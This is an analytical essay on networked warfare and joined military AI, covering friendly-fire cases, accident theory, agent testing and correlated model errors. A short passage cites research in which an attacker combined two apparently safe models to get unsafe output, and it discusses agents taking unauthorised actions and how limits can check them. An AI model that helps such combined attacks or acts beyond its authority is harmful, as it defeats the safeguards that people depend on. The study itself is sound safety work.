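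This account is a reconstruction and probably does not explain everything. The Navy's inquiry put more weight on stress and expectation, because the crew had heard early on that the contact might be an Iranian F-14 fighter and interpreted later data to fit. If the track-number account is right, though, the software worked as its designers intended when it removed a duplicate label, and the mistake arose because a person was still using that label.

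David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, judged the same aircraft to be no threat. The two experienced captains reached opposite conclusions about the airliner even though their ships were exchanging data over the link. RAND's framework for studying networks measures shared information and shared understanding separately, and the Vincennes incident is a strong argument for doing so.

Thirty-six years later, in December 2024, a cruiser of the same class, USS Gettysburg, fired on its own side's fighters in the Red Sea. It was escorting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, and Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships in the area with missiles and drones. The crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for incoming missiles and fired a missile at each. One missile destroyed a fighter, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other missed.

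The Navy's investigation found that the ship had a Link 16 outage and faults in its equipment for identifying friendly aircraft. The crew wrongly believed that these systems were working. No one ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

Supporters of networking can fairly reply that the Gettysburg had too little connection, since a working link would probably have prevented the shootdown by showing the crew where the carrier's fighters were. But the crew had organised its work around a link that it did not know it had lost. Part of the screen can be blank because no friendly aircraft is there or because the link has stopped reporting one, and the two look the same. Losing a voice radio is usually easier to notice, because people stop answering.

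Misidentification was already a familiar problem. American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawks in 1994, and Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. These cases suggest that data sharing consistently gives a force more information and, when the equipment works, usually a good picture of its own side. It gives much less assurance about the enemy or about anything the system has mislabelled, and Link 16 spreads wrong labels as quickly as correct ones.

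### Coordination from below, control from above

The most convincing examples of self-coordination come from small groups with the same training. Fighter pilots told RAND that Link 16 allowed a new kind of ambush. One pilot chases an enemy aircraft towards colleagues who are waiting with their radars off, perhaps hidden in a canyon. The pilots don't need to talk by radio, because the link shows each of them where the others are. The enemy pilot may not know about the waiting fighters until they attack.

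Link 16 also changed the wingman's job. Without it, the wingman mostly guards the leader against attackers from unexpected directions. If the pair has the link and can identify enemy aircraft well, the wingman can attack too. This in effect doubles the pair's firepower, but it leaves one fewer person watching for whatever the link has missed.

Ground forces had a weaker record. RAND found that American units coordinated very well when they were on the offensive and had the initiative, and found "promising instances" of similar coordination when they reacted to attacks. Much of the self-organisation it saw consisted of soldiers building their own databases, chat rooms and discussion groups to fill the gaps between official systems. The officers it surveyed rated these informal networks above the formal ones.

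RAND still had mainly proposals for coordination between neighbouring units. For example, a convoy is supposed to file a movement ticket before it departs, and RAND suggested sending the ticket automatically to every headquarters whose area the convoy would cross. The idea was sensible and would have saved staff some work, but it was modest for a theory that was then about ten years old and whose proponents had promised forces that organised themselves.

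Shared information also lets senior officers take over decisions that the advocates expected it to pass down to the people nearest the fight. The political scientist P. W. Singer wrote in 2009 about "tactical generals", senior officers who use live video to direct small actions that they would once have left to a captain. One four-star general described watching drone footage for about two hours and then personally choosing the size of the bomb.

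Senior involvement is sometimes justified. A general may know about a ceasefire negotiation that a captain has never heard of, and will have to answer for the strike afterwards. RAND recommended a more limited version, "electronic overwatch", in which a command post follows a small unit on the network and is ready to send it intelligence, artillery fire or reinforcements. Headquarters can use much the same equipment to offer help or to take over, and which it does depends on rules, habits and the commander's personality. A shared picture therefore allows units to coordinate themselves but does not make it likely that they will.

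### The favourable evidence on results

The best evidence for the theory dates from before it had a following. In the mid-1990s, at the request of Congress, the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had Link 16 and voice radio with F-15s that had only voice radio. The comparison covered more than 12,000 training sorties, by day and night, in fights ranging from two friendly fighters against two opponents to eight against 16. An AWACS aircraft always directed the friendly side, and the opposing fighters had only voice radio.

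The Air Force counted how many opposing aircraft the friendly side "destroyed" for each aircraft it lost.

| | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 to 1 | 8.11 to 1 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 to 1 | 9.40 to 1 | 2.6 times |

This is a large effect from a large trial, and chance is an unlikely explanation because the improvement was nearly identical by day and by night. The friendly aircraft were otherwise alike. The trial also measured an outcome that matters, whereas many studies of military networks measure how much data moved or how satisfied users were.

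The evidence that Link 16 helped is stronger than the explanation of why it did. To explain the effect, RAND modelled the opening of a single fight between four aircraft on each side. It gave full marks to a position report less than a second old, a quarter of the marks to one between one and ten seconds old, and none to anything older. Those weights make sense for jets, but they also ensure that a fast data link scores far better than a slow voice channel. RAND had no measurements of how the pilots formed their picture of the fight or made decisions during the trial. It relied on formal interviews with two experienced pilots, one of whom had been a key participant, and on conversations with four others. RAND described its conclusions as "not fully conclusive", which seems right.

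The trial was also limited. Pilots had few objects to follow, a powerful radar overhead and a simple goal. The results show how much a working link helps in that setting, but not how a force that has come to rely on the link fights after losing it, which was roughly the Gettysburg's situation.

In a study of ground combat, also from 2005, RAND compared the Army's first Stryker brigade with light infantry brigades that attacked the same mock town in training at Fort Polk, Louisiana. The light infantry lost roughly ten soldiers for each one the opponent lost, while the Stryker brigade lost about one. The Stryker brigade had far better digital communications than older infantry units, but it also had eight-wheeled armoured vehicles, called Strykers, a different organisation and more reconnaissance troops. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of these differences, and nobody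 can say with confidence how much of the tenfold difference in losses came from the network.

According to Government Executive, RAND compared two rescue missions, one by a Stryker unit at Tal Afar in Iraq and the other by American troops in Mogadishu in 1993. RAND concluded that digital networking and satellite voice radio contributed directly to success at Tal Afar. Commanders there made decisions quickly, moved several units together and could talk to the aircraft overhead.

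The Stryker unit also faced fewer enemies and had armour, whereas most of the vehicles in Mogadishu were unarmoured trucks. RAND's analysts reasonably argued that poor communications were partly responsible for the larger enemy force in Mogadishu, because the slow American response gave more fighters time to gather. They had no such answer about the armour, and two battles 11 years apart are too few to separate the causes.

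Many of these studies also had a sponsor with a stake in the findings. The Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski had led, commissioned RAND's Link 16 study, and Garstka was the study's project monitor. The office also sponsored Cammons, Tisserand and colleagues' *Network Centric Warfare Case Study*, on the march to Baghdad. One reviewer of the *NCO Case Study* of American and British operations in Iraq was an officer from the program office for the tracking system that the study examined.

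Favourable findings deserve somewhat less weight when a theory's founders choose the cases and the framework, but that does not make them false. RAND puts its monographs through peer review, and it listed the gaps in its data. The F-15 kill ratios are least affected by the founders' choices, because the Air Force collected them before Cebrowski and Garstka published their article.

### What critics said and how the defenders answered

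Cebrowski and Garstka drew on studies of companies that used information systems to beat their competitors, and predicted that a networked force would leave its enemies no choice but to submit. T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, objected to both the comparison with business and the prediction in an early critique, *War Isn't A Rational Business*. A retailer that loses to a better-run rival may copy it or close, but an army that loses the battle over radio communications can hide, move into a city and fight on for years.

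The war in Iraq supported Hammes on this point. Insurgents did not try to match the American network, and they often chose the time and place of an attack, so they had better information when it mattered. His objection is weaker in air combat, where hiding is hard and a few seconds of warning can decide the outcome.

Garstka gave one of the defenders' two main replies, arguing that the network in Iraq did not have to be perfect. He said commanders had never before had such a picture of their own forces on so large a scale, and he estimated that information had improved by between 10 and 100 times. He was an advocate, and the figure measures information rather than battles won. But his more modest claim, that an imperfect map of friendly units is much better than none, is hard to dispute.

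The second reply was that critics had mistaken the theory for a list of equipment to buy. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* describes network-centric warfare as a matter of human and organisational behaviour, not just technology. Many officers would agree. Lieutenant General Thomas Metz wrote in 2007 that warfare is either "people centric" or "has no centre at all".

This reply makes the theory better advice, because it covers changes to an army's training and organisation as well as its radios. It also makes the theory harder to test. If a well-connected unit does badly, supporters of the theory can always say that its people had not adapted to the network. The claim that good networks help good units that use them well is probably true, but it does little to help a defence minister decide how much to spend.

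### How far the lessons apply to networks with AI

The engineering failures of FCS are a poor guide to Maven's prospects. FCS depended on vehicles, radios and software that all had to be developed at about the same time. Maven already works, has very many users and can be updated without building a new vehicle. AI may also ease the bandwidth problem, because a drone that recognises a truck can send a short message instead of hours of video. But AI cannot restore a link that an opponent has jammed, and small units on the move will still be the hardest to keep connected.

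AI also partly fills the biggest gap in the older networks, which was information about the enemy. Image-recognition models can search far more video than analysts could, and they might have given Marcone a better idea of what was coming. But friendly vehicles on Blue Force Tracker transmit their own positions, and their crews have every reason to want them correct, whereas a box labelled "launcher" is a model's inference about an object whose owner may be trying to disguise it. Both can look equally reliable on a common map. Marcone knew how little information he had, but a commander whose map is full of machine-made labels may find it harder to notice what is missing.

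Commanders could become more tempted to centralise control. A general in 2009 could watch only one drone feed at a time, which limited meddling. Software that summarises hundreds of feeds and proposes actions for each weakens that limit. Self-coordination may also not carry over easily to AI agents. The pilots in the F-15 trials had trained together and could guess each other's next moves, but it would be unwise to assume that agents from different suppliers could do the same.

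Dependence on the network is the problem that applies most directly to joined AI systems. Forces gained the benefits of networks partly by giving up things they would need if the network failed. FCS gave up armour, and wingmen gave up part of their watch. The 18th Airborne Corps, with its much smaller targeting cell, has given up most of the staff who could have checked Maven's work or carried on without it. This tradeoff may well be good while the software is running correctly, but it is much worse during an outage, and worse still if the crew does not know about the outage, as on the Gettysburg.

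The F-15 trials could also serve as a model for testing newer programs. The figures officials have given for Maven and Britain's ASGARD are mostly numbers of users, staff saved and minutes saved. In a comparable trial, similar units would fight with and without the software, and testers would count the correct targets they hit, the wrong ones and their own losses. In some runs, testers should cut the connection or corrupt the shared picture halfway through without telling the crews.

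## Behaviour that appears only when systems are combined

The F-15 trials tested pilots, fighters, radar aircraft and data link together. Most military testing starts with the parts, on the assumption that they will work together if each works alone. That assumption is least reliable when the parts belong to different organisations, as they usually do in a joined military network.

### Systems of systems

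Engineers call such a network a system of systems. *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) sets two conditions for the term. The component systems must be able to do useful work when separated, and their owners must keep running them partly for their own purposes while they are joined. An air-defence network whose radars, fighters and missile batteries belong to several services meets both conditions, but a single missile, however complex, meets neither because its motor is useless without the other parts.

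IEEE's *Systems Of Systems* adds evolutionary development, emergent behaviour and geographic distribution to Maier's two conditions. Maier had considered geographic distribution and rejected it, because if one authority buys and commands an air-defence system, it makes little difference to the design whether the equipment sits on one ship or covers hundreds of square miles.

The two conditions largely determine who can fix a problem. A missile's designer can change any part of the missile, but the designer of a system of systems mostly controls only the interfaces, the points where the parts exchange information. Maier traces many problems to builders who thought they controlled more. CJADC2 fits the definition because each service buys and runs its own part. The invented country's ten air-defence sites could also start as a system of systems, if each site's owners ran it for their own purposes.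 If the final, automated version leaves the sites unable to fight alone, they have become one large system, which a single authority can repair but which has no backup if it fails.

### Surprising, hard to predict and unpredictable

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its components and that nobody can deduce from the components individually. Such behaviour is often the reason for joining systems. A lone radar has to stay on to keep detecting threats, but a networked air defence can choose which radars to switch on and when, which makes each one harder to target.

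Harmful behaviour can emerge from a combination of parts that all work. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced false signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that the legs, the software and the engines all met their specifications. The designers had missed the interaction, but an engineer who compared the legs' behaviour with the software's rule for detecting a landing could have predicted the crash.

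Other emergent behaviour follows from the parts and their connections but would take too long to work out. Ten systems with four operating modes each have 40 modes to test individually, but just over a million combinations. Testing every combination at one a minute would take about two years, without varying the order of events.

Even someone with complete knowledge of the parts, the connections and the starting conditions could not foresee behaviour that is unpredictable in principle. Philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour exists, but accidents like the lander's can happen without it. Better analysis could in principle have caught them, though perhaps not in the time available.

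### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who compared dams with universities, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The argument of Perrow (1999), in *Normal Accidents*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Small faults occur from time to time in any large system.
2. If the system's interactions are complex, faults in different parts can combine in ways that no operator can immediately foresee.
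3. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand it.
4. Extra safeguards do not remove the danger, because they make the system more complex.
5. A complex, tightly coupled system will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later.

Perrow uses "normal" to mean inevitable, not frequent. A system with a 1 percent chance of disaster every year has about a 40 percent chance over 50 years and a 63 percent chance over a century. But if its operators learn from near misses and halve the yearly chance each year, the total chance stays below 2 percent however long the system runs. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that people cannot keep reducing the risk.

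Safeguards can backfire. The publisher of Perrow's book cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Confidence in the space shuttle Challenger's backup seals contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather, when a main seal and its backup both failed. Leveson and colleagues accept this point about backups but object that engineers can also make a system safer by removing a hazard, simplifying the design or loosening the coupling, none of which has to add complexity. The objection is damaging because it means the conclusion does not follow even if the first three premises are true.

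Some of the theory's predictions also fit the accident record poorly. Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining, which he placed much lower, has historically been very dangerous. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred an industry's coupling from its accident rate, which would make the theory circular.

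Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers on the optimistic side studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They credited the good safety records to expertise, constant attention to small problems, duplicate checks and a willingness to let people on the spot decide. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

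Leveson and colleagues doubt that these habits transfer easily. The original researchers chose organisations because of their good records, so they could not tell which habits had produced those records. They watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather. The technology on the carriers had also changed slowly for decades. Aborting a landing is almost always safe, whereas an air-defence crew that holds its fire may let a missile through. A command that receives a new AI model within 30 days of its release has little of the stability these organisations had.

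The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the handling of nuclear weapons and found many near misses. He sided with Perrow, but Leveson and colleagues observe that a reader could take the same cases as evidence of luck or of robust defences. Settling the matter would also require establishing how many barriers remained in each case.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, but that specification may be unsafe when the part is combined with others, as it was on the Mars lander. Investigators should therefore start with a constraint, such as "never fire at friendly aircraft", and ask who was supposed to enforce it at each level, from pilots to generals, and what information they had. This method is more useful to a commander than the conclusion that accidents are inevitable, though it can't guarantee that anyone will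 identify every necessary constraint in advance.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and the crew of an AWACS radar aircraft was responsible for controlling both flights. In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey describe how each group had adapted its work in ways that made sense within its own part of the operation.

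The written rules barred allied aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it. The helicopters had an official exception because they made frequent trips to a town just inside the zone, but nobody told the F-15 pilots. AWACS crews were supposed to pass aircraft entering the zone to a second controller, but they had got used to leaving helicopters with the first because helicopters usually stayed near the edge. That day the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone. The second controller did not know they were there, and the first thought they were still near the boundary.

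Mountains then hid the helicopters from radar, and the AWACS crew let the helicopters' symbol drop from the display. The crew's senior director later explained that the display also fed commanders on the ground, and that the crew did not want to send them an inaccurate position. The symbol had been the only visual reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

Even the flight schedules differed between squadrons. The F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the helicopters' schedule, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and their leader had not asked for the schedule. The commander of the whole operation flew with the F-16s, saw the schedule in their briefings and assumed that everyone had it.

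Snook, an Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, wrote a book about the shootdown. He used the term "practical drift" for the way people's actions slowly move away from written procedures. Each shortcut saves effort and does no visible harm on ordinary days. The shortcuts become dangerous when one unit suddenly depends on another and expects that unit to follow the original rules.

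Drift explains the actions of the controllers and squadrons better than those of the pilots. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) found that the F-15 pilots should have reported the unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the AWACS, who had the authority to stop them. A superior had repeated that instruction about a week earlier. Instead, the lead pilot made one fast pass and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hinds. His wingman radioed "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters, but the leader took this as confirmation that they were Hinds.

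Missing communication links also contributed. The helicopters and fighters were on different radio frequencies, and the Army helicopters lacked the Air Force's new anti-jamming radios. Helicopter crews had asked for a way to talk to the fighters six months before the shootdown, but they received new radios only after it. The Air Force also began listing Black Hawk flight times in the daily air order. The accident shows that two organisations can share a radar aircraft and still have different understandings of which aircraft are flying, but it is weak evidence for keeping systems apart, because both of these sensible remedies added connections.

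### What AI agents add

AI agents often exchange information in ordinary language that one writes and another interprets while the system is running, whereas conventional programs use an interface that engineers specify in advance and can test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planning system with separate agents for supply, strikes and surveillance. Each agent may produce a valid plan, but the plans may assume that the same units will be in different places. Staff officers might have noticed the conflict while talking to each other, but the agents have replaced those conversations.

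An error can also seem more credible as agents repeat it. One agent's guess becomes the next agent's input and then appears in a summary without being marked as a guess. How far the error spreads depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

An agent with persistent memory, which carries notes from one shift to the next, can change its habits even though nobody has changed its software. This resembles the practical drift through which Army and Air Force procedures in Iraq diverged over years. Agents that handle far more tasks could plausibly drift faster, but there is no public evidence of how fast this would happen in a military headquarters.

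The experimental evidence is still thin, and much of it comes from civilian tasks. Richard and colleagues cite five works that bear on the question:

- Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested an attacker who tried to obtain unsafe output from two apparently safe models. Attacked separately, the models complied less than 3 percent of the time. By combining them, the attacker succeeded 43 percent of the time.
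- Emde and colleagues (2026) swapped the software framework that coordinates a group of agents while holding the rest of the test constant. The choice of framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model.
- Dabas and colleagues (2026) changed what agents had stored in memory but kept their tools and surroundings the same. By comparing them with agents that had no memory, they showed that the stored material itself changed the agents' behaviour.
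- Cemri and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. These fall into three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of the work.
- Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) examined ten recent designs for coordinating agents. In seven, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

The 43 percent result is the clearest demonstration that combining safe components can produce an unsafe system, but it involves a deliberate attacker rather than colleagues working together in a command post. The finding on coordination designs is a reason for caution about claims of either benefit or danger, because random variation across a few runs of a multi-agent system can look like either.

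*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. Agents have gained a capability if together they can plan an operation that none of them could plan alone. It would be a more serious problem if the group began to pursue an aim that nobody gave it. The experiments above concern performance, behaviour and misuse, and do not demonstrate a new shared goal.

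Darius and colleagues use scenarios about power grids and social welfare to explore how such problems could affect a society. In one, trading agents on an electricity market copy each other and make prices unstable. These scenarios can show how a failure might happen, but not how often. The 2010 flash crash does show, however, that automated traders can disrupt a real market.

### Why tests of the parts do not certify the whole

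Richard and colleagues studied what military testers take for granted by collecting 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewing about a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What established tests assume | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents combine actions in new ways |
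| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Agents choose their own sources |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay fixed | Agents can gain tools and helpers after certification |
| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Early differences carry through many steps |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
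| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents can reorder their priorities |
| Composability | A part's test results remain a good guide once it joins the whole | Its inputs now come from other agents |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Speed, delegation and opacity make this harder |

The most important assumption for a joined network is composability, meaning that agents which work when tested separately will also work together. Suppose ten agents work in a chain, and each does its task correctly 99 percent of the time in testing. If their errors were independent, the chain would work about 90 percent of the time, and a commander could decide whether that was good enough. But the seventh agent was tested on clean inputs, and in the chain it receives the sixth agent's output, which may contain errors. Testing each agent separately would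 also miss cases where two agents produce plans that are valid on their own but contradict each other.

Testing the whole network is necessary but not sufficient, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the network's membership changes. Reid and colleagues (2025), quoted in the review, write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They would reopen the safety case for the whole group whenever an agent joins or the structure changes.

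Richard and colleagues think testers can still support four narrower claims, provided that the methods mature:

- **A bounded mission.** Testers certify an agent for a stated role and conditions, such as proposing supply routes in one theatre.
- **Correct steps as well as correct answers.** Evaluators inspect the path, so a good plan that an agent reached through an unauthorised action counts as a failure.
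- **Enforceable limits.** Separate software checks a high-consequence action against a rule before the action takes effect.
- **Known variation.** Testers run the same task many times and report how widely the results differ.

Enforceable limits are probably the most valuable of these in a network that can lead to weapons fire. Software could have held the F-15s' missiles until the officer on the AWACS approved the shot, a step the pilots skipped. But such a check can fail when its information is incomplete. If the software had compared the contacts with the F-15 squadron's flight schedule, it would have found no friendly helicopters and let the pilots fire.

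The review infers these weaknesses from how agents and tests work and includes no new tests. Classified programs may have better methods than the public documents describe. Even so, the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims that a whole agent network is safe because its components passed their tests.

Some evidence about a system can come only from using it, so Richard and colleagues want the decision to field it to remain open. They also want test results to have an expiry date and the remaining uncertainty to have a named owner. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models, some test results could expire almost every month.

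## Failures that share a cause

Two failures are independent if one does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both happen is then the product of their separate probabilities. In a common-cause failure, the parts fail for the same reason, so multiplying their separate probabilities greatly underestimates the probability that both happen.

Separate systems share some things too, but an integrated force shares many more:

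- **A model.** If it mistakes one type of airliner for a bomber, so does every site that runs it.
- **Training data.** Two companies can build different models from the same photographs, and both models may learn that any truck under netting is a launcher.
- **A target database.** If nobody updates an entry after a barracks becomes a clinic, the entry is wrong for every planner who looks it up.
- **A software update.** It can reach thousands of machines within minutes, and so can a defect in it.
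- **A communications provider.** Units that never talk to each other can still lose their links at the same moment.
- **A supplier.** Products that look unrelated may contain the same code, or need the same few engineers to repair them.

Training data is probably the easiest shared cause of failure to overlook, because competing companies may have used the same public sources without knowing it.

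### Ten sites and one shared fault

Suppose that each of the invented country's ten air-defence sites mislabels one object in a hundred, and that all ten track the same object. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10^-20. At one object a minute, this would happen about once every 190 trillion years.

The beta-factor model, a standard tool of reliability engineering, drops the assumption of full independence. It splits each part's failure probability, q, into a portion that strikes all the parts at once and a portion that strikes each part separately. Beta (β) is the common share. For n parts:

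P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

If each site is wrong about 1% of objects and a tenth of those errors have a common cause, all ten will be wrong about the same object roughly once in 1,000 objects (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). At one object a minute, that is about once every 17 hours. Independent errors would almost never coincide at all ten sites, so even a small common share greatly raises the rate of joint failure. The lecture notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) work through the same case with a common share of 1% (a beta of 0.01) and get one in 10,000.

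Each site is wrong 1 percent of the time with or without the common cause, so the average number of sites that are wrong about an object is 0.1 in both cases. A test that measures only average accuracy would therefore give both networks the same score.

The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause, if it occurs, hits every part. A real one might disable only three sites of ten. Analysts of American nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, according to *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and can estimate the numbers in them from records of past failures. Armed forces have published no comparable record for their AI, so the "tenth" in this example is an assumption.

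### When one better model is worth sharing

The country now replaces its ten programs with copies of a single model that is wrong about only 0.2 percent of objects. Whenever one copy is wrong about an object, the others are too.

| | Ten programs, independent errors | Ten programs, a tenth of errors common | One better model, all errors common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate at each site | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
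| Average number of sites in error | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Chance that at least one site is wrong | 9.6% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Chance that all ten are wrong | 10^-20 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The average improves fivefold and most days bring fewer failures, but every failure is now a failure of the whole system. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much worse it is for everything to fail at once than for one part to fail alone.

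If one site's error causes 1 unit of harm and a total failure causes T units, ten independent programs cause an average of 0.1 units per object, and the shared model causes 0.002 × T. The shared model is better as long as T is below 50, that is, as long as a total failure is less than five times as bad as ten separate errors. If a tenth of the old programs' errors occurred in all ten at once anyway, the threshold rises to 90. A planner who assumes the old programs were fully independent will therefore underrate the shared model.

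If the ten sites guard ten distant towns against single drones, T is probably close to 10 and the country should take the better model. If they all guard the capital, an error at one site may do almost no harm because its neighbours can still fire, but a total failure lets the whole attack through. T could then easily exceed 90.

Sites with overlapping coverage can also combine their results by majority vote. If three of the old programs made independent errors, the majority would be wrong only 0.03 percent of the time, or 0.12 percent if a tenth of the errors were shared. Both rates are lower than the better model's 0.2 percent, which voting can't reduce because identical copies make the same errors. The older programs can therefore be more accurate together, provided their errors are different enough.

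### Programs written apart that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and computers run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. Engineers have long hoped that the versions would contain different errors. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), the classic test of this central assumption, used an anti-missile program.

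Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar reflections to determine whether to launch an interceptor. They did not discuss the task with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million more tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

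The common faults in the preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities, so the students had not simply learned the same bad habits from one teacher. Several faults were mistakes in geometry. One way to check whether three radar points lie on a line is to measure the angle at one of them. More than one student remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody.

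The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the experiment covered only one problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may help less than it would if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Geometry was again the main problem. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

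Across every possible group of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 tests on its own. The worst groups still failed 419 tests, apparently because at least two of their three programs had the same fault. Voting can correct a mistake only when most of the programs don't make it.

Using different AI models to write the versions helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions written by different models raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the versions, the figure was below 30 percent.

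### Different AI models, similar mistakes

A force could also buy its models from competing companies and hope that the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choice. On another set with more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs.

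Some shared errors are to be expected, because strong models get only the hard questions wrong and a hard question often has one tempting wrong answer. These errors still matter to an air-defence crew, because a good decoy is also a tempting wrong answer.

When models tend to make the same errors, a majority vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.

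Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the problem as the number of independent votes that a panel is worth. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, then:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models in Kohli's study came from seven families, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. People judging the same items were less alike, and were equivalent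 to between four and six independent votes.

Correlations between pairs of models can still fail to show how often all the models are wrong together. For example, three models might each make ten errors on the same 100 objects, with every pair sharing three of them. The pairwise figures are the same whether every pair shares errors on the same three objects, so that all three models are wrong together three times, or each pair shares errors on different objects, so that all three are never wrong together.

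*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found this gap in practice. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while a calculation from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The observed figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems. The format of the task also matters a great deal. On a multiple-choice science test, at least one model got each question right, but when Chen asked for free answers to the same questions, all the models tested failed on 12.7 percent. With 67 models and four options, at least one model usually guesses right, but a targeting model that must give coordinates has no short list of options to guess from.

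These results bear directly on the choice between ten old programs and one better model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models are both wrong. Their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly with a second method of reading the models. This share depended more on how accurate each model was than on whether the two came from the same family.

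Suppose two of the country's sites must agree before either fires. With a 1 percent error rate at each and a correlation of 0.26, both are wrong about 0.27 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for the single shared model. The two separate programs do better only if their correlation is below about 0.19. On these numbers, a planner should usually prefer the more accurate shared model to two separate, less accurate ones. The numbers should be treated with caution, however, because Gorbett and colleagues measured language models that judged written claims and were wrong far more often than 1 percent of the time. A radar and a camera may well differ more than two language models do, because fog that blinds the camera leaves the radar working.

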